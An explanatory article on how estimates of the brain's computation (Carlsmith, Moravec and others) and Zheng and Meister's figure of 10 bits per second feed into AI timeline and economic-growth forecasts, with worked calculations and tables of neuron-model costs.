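# Brain Computation Estimates in AI Timelines and Growth Projections

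## How a figure for the brain becomes a forecast

Brain-based forecasting is a family of methods for estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) could match people at cognitive work. Forecasters start with a figure for how much computation the human brain does, use it to derive the computing power a machine would need, and then estimate when somebody could afford that much. The roboticist Hans Moravec was making such calculations in the early 1970s. More recent authors also use the brain figure in models of economic growth, where it helps determine how many workers' worth of cognitive labour a given stock of computer chips could supply.

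### Why start from the brain

The brain is the only known system with the full range of human abilities, so whatever computation it does must be enough to produce them. This gives forecasters a physical basis for their estimates in a field where opinion is a poor guide. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for human-level AI was either 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it.

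The brain is evidence of how much computation is enough for human-level performance, but it does not show how much is necessary. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his study for the funder Open Philanthropy, explains this with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge and have only one existing bridge to learn from. If you count 100,000 bricks in it, you know that 100,000 are enough. You do not know how many fewer would do, because you have studied only one example and have no theory of efficient bridges.

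The brain does not do arithmetic on stored numbers as a computer does, so even a claim that some amount of computing power would be enough to match it depends on estimating how many computer operations could do the work of its biological processes. A mistake in this conversion could make the figure too low. Carlsmith therefore avoids speaking of the computing power "equivalent" to a brain, which he thinks is an ill-defined notion. He asks how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software.

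A correct brain figure is an upper limit on the minimum computation needed, but the first working design could use more than that. Engineers might need less than the brain does, since evolution had to fit the organ into a skull, run it on little energy and build on earlier designs. They might also need more, if their software is less efficient than the brain's. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), the best-known forecast of this type (TAI stands for transformative AI), allows for the second possibility by centring its estimate for the machine on ten times the brain's computation. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a lay summary of Cotra's report, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method and still finds it useful. His reply to sceptics is titled *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

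### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation: an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. The two are easy to confuse. A footnote in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth by the research group Epoch AI, expands FLOP as "floating point operations per second", although the training runs in the model are measured in total operations. According to *GATE*, the H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and costs about $30,000. Running for a year, it performs roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP.

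The numbers are so large and uncertain that forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Going from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, a factor of 1,000, is three OOMs. The base-10 logarithm (log₁₀) converts a ratio into OOMs, so a doubling is log₁₀(2), or about 0.3 OOMs.

Bits per second measure the information rate, which is how much uncertainty a channel, or a person's behaviour, resolves each second. The answer to a yes-or-no question resolves one bit if both answers were equally likely. A chess program may do billions of operations before it picks one of about thirty legal moves, and the choice carries about five bits. A process can therefore have a low information rate and still involve a great deal of computation.

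Run-time compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate a finished system, while training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it. Training runs the system through a task a very large number of times while an algorithm adjusts its internal settings. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played about 5 million games in training. *GATE* treats training as a fixed cost and running as a recurring one. The developer pays once for the trained settings and can then copy them freely, but each copy in use needs its own chips.

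Effective compute, as Davidson (2023) defines it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. Algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations needed for a given level of performance, so he treats it as equivalent to acquiring more hardware. In his example, one FLOP used for training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. *GATE* cites studies in which the compute needed for a fixed benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months, a reduction of about 0.2 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

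### The chain

With these terms in place, the calculation has five steps.

1. Estimate the brain's computation in FLOP/s. Carlsmith's central figure is 10¹⁵.
2. Convert it to a training requirement. This takes an assumption about how much efficiency the machine gains or loses against the brain, and another about how much experience it needs in order to learn.
3. Project the effective compute of the largest training run in each future year. Davidson obtains it by multiplying software quality, FLOP per dollar, and dollars spent.
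4. Read off the year in which the projection reaches the requirement.
5. Feed the run-time figure into a model of takeoff (how fast AI goes from doing some cognitive work to doing all of it, or far beyond) or of economic growth.

The brain figure appears twice in this chain. It helps set the date through the training requirement, and in the fifth step it is the amount of computing power each artificial worker uses.

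Steps three and four reduce to one line if effective compute grows by the same factor every year. After *t* years, present compute has been through that factor *t* times. Setting the result equal to the requirement and solving for *t* gives the skeleton of every forecast of this kind:

**years to threshold = log₁₀(required compute ÷ present compute) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)**

The top of the fraction is a distance in OOMs, and the bottom is a speed in OOMs per year.

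Suppose, for illustration, that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and that a machine with human-level ability needs the same. Suppose also that training requires running the machine for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of experience, which developers would spread across many copies running in parallel. Training then takes 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10³¹ FLOP. If the largest training run to date used 10²⁶ FLOP, effective compute must grow by five orders of magnitude. If it grows by a factor of 3.16 a year, or half an order of magnitude, it will reach the threshold in ten years.

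If the brain figure is ten times too low, the requirement rises to 10³², the distance to six orders of magnitude, and the wait to twelve years. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the requirement, multiplying the requirement by ten adds two years, however long the original wait.

The speed combines several trends. In the example, better software might contribute 0.2 OOMs a year, cheaper hardware 0.1 and larger budgets 0.2. These rates add because OOMs are logarithms of growth factors, which multiply. Budgets cannot grow faster than the economy forever. If they level off after five years, the developers have covered 2.5 OOMs and must cover the other 2.5 at 0.3 a year, which takes a little over eight years. The forecast moves from ten years to about thirteen, although the brain figure is unchanged. Forecasters therefore project each trend separately and use the one-line formula to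 check the result.

Davidson applies the same kind of calculation to the gap between AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. He guesses that the latter needs 4 OOMs more effective training compute. At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, closing the gap would take eight years. This simplified version leaves out the help AI would give to research, which his full model includes.

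For the fifth step, *GATE* divides the run-time compute that an economy assigns to a task by the amount the task requires, and calls the result the number of "digital workers". In the invented example, a worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a million H100s would run a million workers. Each worker would require $30,000 of chips, not counting power, cooling or networking. If the brain figure were ten times higher, the same chips would run 100,000 workers at $300,000 each.

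The chips used for training can also run the workers once training ends. A developer who finishes the 10³¹ FLOP run in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months, has 10²⁴ effective FLOP/s. If software gains help running as much as they help training, that is enough for a billion workers on the day training ends. Raising the brain figure tenfold doesn't change this number, because the developer would have needed a cluster ten times as powerful to finish training in the same time, but the workers would arrive two years later.

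### Running, training and doing

People discussing brain-based forecasts tend to confuse three questions: what hardware could run a human-level system, what it would cost to train one, and when someone will do it.

By Carlsmith's central estimate, hardware that could run such a system already existed in 2020. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and a $10,000 graphics chip performed up to 10¹⁴. Carlsmith warned against concluding that human-level AI was close. A computer also needs enough memory and enough bandwidth to move data in and out of it, and above all, someone has to create the software.

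The two measures differ most for training. In the invented example, a single chip of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could run the finished system from the first day, ten years before anyone could train it, but that chip alone would need 300 million years to do the training. People often compare a chip's speed with the brain's and announce that the threshold has passed, which confuses FLOP/s with FLOP. The difference in cost is just as large. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* reported that, under the more demanding assumptions in Cotra's framework, a training run would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than the world's total wealth.

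Developers may not train transformative AI as soon as they can afford to. Cotra's method dates it to the point where the falling cost of training meets the rising amount developers can spend, which assumes that computing power is the bottleneck. Karnofsky points out that developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the system an enormous number of tries at the task, and this last step might be prohibitively hard. He still thinks the method is more likely to give a date that is too late than too early, because developers may find a cheaper approach than brute-force training first. Deployment adds another difficulty. Davidson distinguishes AI that could readily *perform* a task from AI that could readily *automate* it, because automating it also requires enough chips to replace everyone who does the work.

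Moravec found early on that a machine could be possible without anyone building it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls estimating the brain at 10¹² operations per second when AI researchers had machines that did 10⁶, a gap of six OOMs. Transistor prices were falling a hundredfold per decade, or 0.2 OOMs a year, so the skeleton formula gives thirty years on a fixed budget. Moravec thought ten years would be enough if a government spent a few billion dollars wiring together a million single-chip computers, an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the decade it was clear to him that no such project was coming.

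By 1998, when he published *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec had built cost into his forecast. He judged the largest supercomputers to be within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, but saw no reason why anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. He therefore extrapolated to the date when a machine costing about $1,000 would have the required power. This choice of budget moved his answer by decades, though his figure for the brain stayed the same.

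Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil worked mainly from the hardware needed to run a mind, and argued separately about where the software would come from. Cotra based the comparison on training compute instead and added a projection of algorithmic progress. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Epoch AI kept her method for setting the compute requirement and modelled how AI that takes over part of the research would shorten the time needed to meet it.

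## Choosing what to measure: information rate or computation

Every brain-based forecast starts from a number for the brain, and the forecaster must first choose what that number measures. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s counts operations. A more recent and much publicised figure, 10 bits per second, measures how much information a person's behaviour carries. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) draws on measurements going back to the 1950s to argue that people perceive, act and think at roughly this rate in almost any task.

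People easily confuse the two figures because both describe how fast the brain is, but using the information rate as the computation estimate causes a large error. In the previous section's worked example, using 10 operations per second instead of 10¹⁵ would reduce training to 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single H100 chip would finish in under two minutes. The New York Times (2024) compared the brain's 10 bits per second with the 262 million bits per second that a typical American home can download, a ratio of 26 million to one. A reader could wrongly conclude from this that very modest hardware would be enough to do a person's thinking.

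### How Zheng and Meister define the rate

Zheng and Meister ask how well an observer could predict what a person will do in the next second. The observer lists the possible actions and gives each one, aᵢ, a probability p(aᵢ). The observer's uncertainty is the entropy of this list, a quantity from the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s:

**H(A) = −Σ p(aᵢ) log₂ p(aᵢ)**

Eight equally likely actions give an entropy of 3 bits. An unconscious person's behavior is almost completely predictable, so its entropy is close to zero.

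The result depends on how finely the observer measures. If someone scratches a toe, an observer who records the movement in microns will distinguish far more actions than one who records it in centimetres, and will arrive at a larger entropy. Zheng and Meister get round this by giving the person a task. For a typist copying a manuscript, hitting a different key is a different action. Hitting the same key a millisecond later leaves the text unchanged, so they treat the difference as noise and subtract it:

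**I = H(A) − H(A|C)**

H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the whole context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. If the typist makes no mistakes, an observer who can see the manuscript knows every keystroke in advance. H(A|C) is then zero, and all of H(A) counts as information the typist has carried from the page to the keyboard.

An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. With thirty equally likely keys, each keystroke would carry about five bits, and the typist would reach 50 bits per second. But English is highly predictable, and a reader who has seen the start of a word can often supply the rest. Zheng and Meister use Shannon's estimate from 1951 that a character of English text carries only about one bit:

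**2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s**

Expert typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people type well below this rate. According to The New York Times, researchers in Finland analysed 136 million keystrokes by 168,000 volunteers and found an average of 51 words a minute, which is about four bits per second.

Zheng and Meister list eleven other activities alongside typing:

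| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a flashing light | about 5 |
| Tetris, top-ranked players | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| StarCraft, professional players | 10 |
| Rapid arm movements between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
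| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded is a useful example because it separates perception from movement. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and the record holder looked at the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Blindfolded solvers tend to spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it. Zheng and Meister would expect a very different balance if finger speed were the limit.

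The estimates in the table range from about 5 to 50, a wider spread than the headline figure suggests. Spoken language has two estimates, 13 and 39. The lower one is based on counting characters at a comfortable lecturing pace. The higher one comes from a study of speech recordings and, as Zheng and Meister note, still includes much of the redundancy of language.

Other laboratories have found rates of the same order or lower. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, and estimated from their accuracy that they could process 3 to 4 bits per second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) reported 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for pointing with a computer mouse.

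It is less certain that the rate is constant. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) point out that earlier researchers found a fixed rate using simple choices between a few options. When people instead tracked something by eye and hand, Lam and Zénon found that the rate rose with the task's difficulty. The figure of 10 bits per second is best taken as a typical order of magnitude for people working hard at a task.

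### What comes in and what stays

The senses take in far more than this. A cone, one of the eye's light-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in one eye have a combined capacity of about 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to 10⁹, divide by 10, and call the result, 10⁸, the "sifting number". In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with the two researchers, Meister complains that psychologists studying attention write about factor-of-two effects when a factor of 100 million remains to be explained.

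The sifting number is the ratio of the maximum rate at which the cones could transmit information to the rate at which a person uses it in a task. The retina accounts for part of the difference. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Even when strong stimuli drive them at 50 spikes (electrical pulses) a second, with about 2 bits in each spike, they carry no more than 10⁸ bits per second in total. A comparison that began at the optic nerve would give a ratio of 10⁷, which is still a large gap to explain.

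Estimates of what people remember are lower still. McDonnell, Ikeda and Manton (2018), in *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience*, report that the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people learn about 2 bits per second. After accounting for forgetting, a person would retain about two billion bits over a lifetime, or about 240 megabytes. Zheng and Meister instead calculate an upper limit of 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes, for someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for a hundred years.

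The brain appears to have room for much more information than a person needs to store. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, by an estimated 5 bits for the strength of each, and get roughly 50 terabytes. They calculate that this is about four orders of magnitude more than a person could ever need, although they consider the 50 terabytes a vast overestimate. Landauer had reached a similar conclusion and suggested that memory might work through "profligate use of capacity". A forecaster therefore can't infer how much machinery the brain has from the amount of information it handles.

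### Objections to the figure

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. In 2025 he and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites the reply as an example of the upset Zheng and Meister's claim has caused.

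Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the subject, roughly estimates how much posture might add. It counts 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, sampled ten times a second. Each group contributes log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, per sample, for a total of about 465 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's measure would give a lower figure, because a knee's position is largely predictable from its position a tenth of a second earlier and from what the hip is doing. But ten positions per joint is a crude description, and a finer one would raise the total.

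Zheng and Meister answer a related objection, that the brain unconsciously absorbs a great deal from its surroundings. They cite experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and saw only edges within about 20 degrees of the vertical. Part of the kittens' visual cortex reorganised as a result. Even if a kitten's brain captured the change perfectly, narrowing the range of angles from 180 degrees to 40 would convey only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, over the whole period. This is a good reply about unconscious learning, but it does not address Sauerbrei's point about moment-to-moment control of the body.

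Zheng and Meister's calculation for a fly comes closer to measuring automatic control. They used recordings from other researchers, who had tethered a fly, rotated its surroundings and measured the twisting force it produced as it tried to turn. Zheng and Meister obtain 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in the fly's visual system transmits about the same kind of motion. The result suggests that automatic control may also run at a low rate, but it covers only one dimension of steering, and they accept that an insect in free flight may reach a higher rate. Nobody they asked in the field knew of an attempt to measure the rate for the whole fly.

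Some people object because their own experience seems so rich. Vision is sharp only within a few degrees of the centre of gaze, and we fill in the rest by moving our eyes, though most of us feel that we see an entire scene in sharp detail. Feats of visual memory also require less information than they seem to. Zheng and Meister consider an artist who draws a city from memory after a 45-minute helicopter flight. If he placed 1,000 buildings correctly, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have acquired 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second. They know of one report that would require around 100 bits per second. It comes from an experiment on one person's memory for patterns of random dots, and they doubt it because no supporting reports have appeared.

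In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026), a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, interprets the figure of 10 bits per second more narrowly, in a way that accommodates Sauerbrei's point. Jiang takes it to measure only task-relevant information, meaning how quickly a person makes choices that alter the outcome. To turn one face of a Rubik's cube, a solver has to position the fingers, steady the grip, coordinate muscles and correct by touch, but all of this serves a single decision, and only that decision counts. On this reading, the signals that keep a person upright may be numerous, but they fall outside what Zheng and Meister set out to measure.

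Jiang also notes that all the existing estimates come from people acting through their natural bodies. These estimates therefore don't rule out that plans or meanings form inside the brain faster than anyone can express them. Implants that bypass the body could eventually test this, and Zheng and Meister predict that a person using one would still communicate at about 10 bits per second. The devices they describe are too slow to settle the question. One decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decodes speech at 62 words a minute, half the speed of the typist.

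### Why a low rate puts no ceiling on computation

Neither 10 nor several hundred bits per second limits how much computation the brain does, so the dispute over the true rate matters less to a forecaster than it might seem. Suppose the chess program from the previous section, with its five bits a move, performs 10⁹ operations per second. If it moves once a second, it outputs about 5 bits per second. If it searches for 100 seconds before each move, it outputs only 0.05 bits per second but still performs 10⁹ operations per second, or 10¹¹ per move. Conversely, a computer copying a file can move billions of bits per second while doing hardly any arithmetic.

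Entropy depends on the number of possible outcomes and their probabilities, not on how much work went into selecting one. Shannon devised information theory to help engineers compress messages and send them reliably, and McDonnell and colleagues warn against assuming, without further justification, that its quantities are meaningful outside that setting.

AlexNet, a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs, shows the same gap between information output and computation. It assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, so an answer carries about 10 bits, as much as one second of fast typing. To produce that answer, it processes a 1.2-million-bit image through 650,000 artificial neurons.

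Zheng and Meister compare the brain with AlexNet to ask why the brain is so large. They estimate that the network's 650,000 neurons would fit into a few square millimetres of cortex. A realistic model of simple decision-making needs only 2,000 neurons, and a fruit fly can fly, navigate, mate and fight with fewer than 200,000. The human prefrontal cortex, which they associate with slow, deliberate thought, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. They find it hard to see why a brain with these resources should pursue only one train of thought at a time.

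The comparisons give some support to the idea that much of the brain's computation is unnecessary and that the brain figure should come down, because the brain is only an example of how much is enough. That support comes from counting neurons in circuits that do limited jobs, so it would be no stronger or weaker if people typed ten times faster. Zheng and Meister also suggest a use for the apparently surplus neurons. Everyday life consists of thousands of very short tasks (making tea takes 45 of them), and the brain may need a lot of circuitry to switch the right information to the right place several times a second.

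*Artificial Stupidity*, a 2020 paper on human limits that designers might build into AI, treats information rate and computation separately. It describes bottlenecks in how much information people can process, such as the small number of items they can hold in mind, and then, under a different heading, gives an upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second for the brain.

### Where an information rate could enter a forecast

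The Cotra, Davidson and *GATE* models are all based on quantities of computation. So is *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, which estimated in January 2026 that engineers may be able to emulate a brain around 2040. It counts the proteins, ribosomes and other molecules in about 10¹¹ brain cells and multiplies by the number of operations each molecule could perform. Any link between 10 bits per second and the date of human-level AI must therefore be inferred from how these calculations work. An information rate could plausibly enter them through signalling between neurons, the data a person learns from, or the conversion of AI output into workers.

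Signalling between neurons could help to bound the brain's computation, since neurons that work on a problem together have to exchange their results. One of Carlsmith's methods estimates computation from communication inside the brain. The relevant rate is the traffic between cells, which is far greater than the information rate of behaviour. A neuron in the cortex typically fires a few times a second, so at 2 bits per spike it transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person does by typing. If all 10¹¹ neurons did the same, the total would be 10¹² bits per second. To convert this to FLOP/s, the forecaster still has to assume a number of operations per bit. Correcting the behavioural figure from 10 to 1,000 bits per second would not change the estimate, because it is based on recordings from neurons rather than typing speed.

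A human lifetime could also serve as a guide to how much data a machine needs for training, but the estimate depends on which information the forecaster counts. In thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, one eye could take in up to 10¹⁸ bits, while a person working constantly at 10 bits per second would use 10¹⁰. Landauer estimated that 2 × 10⁹ bits remain in memory at the end of a life. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by almost nine orders of magnitude. None of them includes what a person inherits, which Zheng and Meister put at no more than 6 × 10⁹ bits, the full length of the human genome.

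The same choice arises in measuring a machine's training data. AlexNet learned from about a million photographs, which at 1.2 million bits each contain roughly 10¹² bits, but the labels identifying their contents amount to only about 10⁷ bits. Developers have to pay to process every image in full, including the irrelevant parts. For estimating cost, raw sensory intake is therefore a closer counterpart to training data than the few bits that affect a person's behaviour. Even a correct count of bits would not give the training compute, which also depends on how many operations the system performs on each example and how many times each example is used.

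The human output rate could matter again when a forecaster converts AI output into a number of workers. Language models produce text in tokens, or fragments of words. If a token averages four characters of English and each character carries one bit, the typist's 10 bits per second equals 2.5 tokens per second, and a chip that generates 250 tokens per second does the work of a hundred typists. Organisers of StarCraft tournaments use a comparable standard when they limit competing programs to a rate of actions that a human player could sustain.

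The problem with this conversion is that 120 words a minute is a speed for copying text. Someone who spends an eight-hour day drafting 1,000 words of a report averages about 0.17 bits per second, and by that standard the same chip would replace nearly 6,000 people. Most of the writer's effort goes into deciding what to write, which a measure of output doesn't capture. Similarly, if a model generates a lot of reasoning before a short answer, counting all its tokens would exaggerate how much finished work it produces. *GATE* avoids the problem because it counts its digital workers by compute alone and so needs no human output rate.

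## Estimating the brain's operations per second

Estimators can't measure the brain's operations directly, so they start from something they can measure, such as the number of synapses or the brain's energy use, and convert it into FLOP/s. Published estimates range from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Most of the disagreement comes from the conversion, especially from how much biological detail each estimator thinks a computer would have to reproduce.

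### Moravec's retina

Moravec's first figure, 10¹², came from comparing switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits. In the mid-1980s he tried a different approach, comparing what a piece of the brain does with what a program does. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it well and robot-vision programs already did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the calculation as follows:

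1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. The retina therefore makes about a million detections per image.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, or 10⁸ for the whole image.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, which comes to 10⁹ instructions per second.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

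The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, has the least support. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second. He later scaled by volume instead, which raised the estimate tenfold, to 10¹⁴. He explained in 2004 that he made the change because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His 1998 text puts 10⁸ neurons in the retina and 10¹¹ in the brain, and scaling by that ratio would give only 10¹². The choice between neuron count and volume can therefore change the estimate by a factor of 100, even when the figure for the retina stays the same.

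The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation in *Brain limits*. He assumed 100 additions for each detection and 100 detections a second for each of the million fibres. This gave 10¹⁰ operations per second for the retina, ten times Moravec's figure. He then assumed the brain was 100 to 10,000 times larger than the retina, depending on how many neurons it has, and arrived at 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second. He said this agreed well with Moravec's estimate, although the two used different figures for the retina and different scaling factors.

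Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It also assumes that the retina only detects edges and motion. Carlsmith objects that the retina can also anticipate movement, signal that an expected stimulus is missing and adapt to different lighting.

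### Counting spikes at synapses

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), the full report behind the summary cited earlier, uses four methods of estimation. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, but he warns that the way he found them may have favoured people who expect low figures.

He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's machinery in enough detail to perform its tasks. A neuron can affect behaviour only through the signals it sends to other cells, so a model that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. The main signal is the spike, an electrical pulse that travels along a neuron's output fibre to its synapses. There it triggers the release of chemicals that raise or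 lower the voltage of the next neuron, which fires its own spike if the voltage rises far enough.

The cost of modelling these arrivals is a product of three numbers:

**FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse**

| Input | Low | High | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 1 OOM |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 | 1 OOM |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 | 2 OOMs |
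| Product | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 4 OOMs |

The FLOP per spike accounts for half of the total spread and is the hardest input to estimate. Better microscopes and recordings could narrow the ranges for the number of synapses and the firing rate, but the FLOP per spike depends on which features of a synapse matter for thinking, and nobody has a direct way to measure that. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives 10¹⁴·⁵ × 10⁻⁰·⁵ × 10¹, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

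Carlsmith estimates the firing rate mainly from the brain's energy limits. He cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. At 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Recordings usually show higher rates, but they may be biased because an electrode is more likely to pick up an active neuron than a silent one.

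Many earlier authors assumed far more spikes. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations a second and got 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. In 1998, Nick Bostrom used 100 signals a second and got 10¹⁷. But in 2017, the physicist Max Tegmark assumed about one a second and got 10¹⁵. All three used essentially the same formula, so if it left out something important, all three estimates would be wrong. Carlsmith thinks 100 spikes a second is too high. He considers ten a second more plausible, which would raise the top of his range by one order of magnitude.

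The low figure is one FLOP per spike because, in the simplest model of a synapse, an arriving spike adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. The addition need not be very precise, since most estimates put the information stored in a synapse at a few bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough. For the high figure, Carlsmith starts from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate that it takes 40 FLOP to follow the electrical effect of a spike as it rises and fades over 20 milliseconds. He rounds this up to 100 to allow for complications he may have missed.

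The formula also assumes that a synapse requires no computation between spikes. But some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, a figure that must still be multiplied by the number of FLOP per update. Counting these updates would raise the estimate by three or four orders of magnitude, more than any single input in the table would. Carlsmith regards the extra computation as an engineering problem and leaves it out of his estimate.

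### Processes inside the neuron

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires, and Carlsmith adds a separate allowance for this. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but simulations typically update each neuron a thousand times a second or more. The synapse estimate counts only arriving spikes, at most about one a second per synapse. The more frequent updates can therefore offset the smaller number of neurons.

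Neuroscientists have models of firing at many levels of detail, and Carlsmith works out what several would cost for a whole brain:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP per time step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 per 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich spiking model | 13 per 1 ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, treating the cell as one compartment | 120 per 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
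| Deep network imitating a detailed neuron model | 10⁷ per 1 ms | 10²¹ |
| The detailed neuron model itself (very rough) | 10¹⁰ per 1 ms | 10²⁴ |

He uses the first three rows as his range. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents across a neuron's membrane, seems to him more than the brain's tasks require, so he treats 10¹⁷ as a high estimate. He adds this allowance to the synapse budget rather than multiplying the two, so even with both at their maximum the total is 2 × 10¹⁷, which hardly changes the range.

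The estimate also has to include learning, because synapses change in strength with experience. Carlsmith guesses that learning takes between 1 and 100 FLOP per spike, the same range as transmitting the signal. In the standard training method for artificial networks, calculating the changes takes about as much computation as running the network, so learning would roughly double the total. Many biological changes are also slow or rare. Over two weeks, adult mice in one experiment replaced only 3 to 5 percent of the tiny spines on which most synapses sit. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that learning could take more computation if the brain also adjusts its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane, because it would then have many more things to update than synapses.

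Neurons also influence each other through hormones, gases and electric fields, and through non-neuronal cells called glia. Carlsmith accepts that some of these mechanisms matter for behaviour but doubts that they add much computation, because they tend to be slower than spikes, less precisely targeted or less frequent. For example, a nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a relatively large signalling molecule that spreads between cells.

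A process's speed is a reasonable guide to how much computation it requires, though a slow process could still be complicated. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how little anyone knows here. Researchers have had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He does not think a shortage of FLOP/s was the main obstacle.

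### Is one neuron a deep network?

The fourth row of the table comes from the most serious challenge to Carlsmith's range, a paper by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London that circulated in 2020 and appeared in *Neuron* in 2021. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict the model's voltage and its spikes to the millisecond. Good predictions required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage.

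Carlsmith calculated how much computation this network needs. For each millisecond of simulated time, the first layer multiplies 1,278 inputs by weights at 35 time points for each of 128 channels, a total of 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers add 3.4 million. Each multiplication is paired with an addition, so the network needs nearly 20 million FLOP per simulated millisecond, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ per simulated second. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate.

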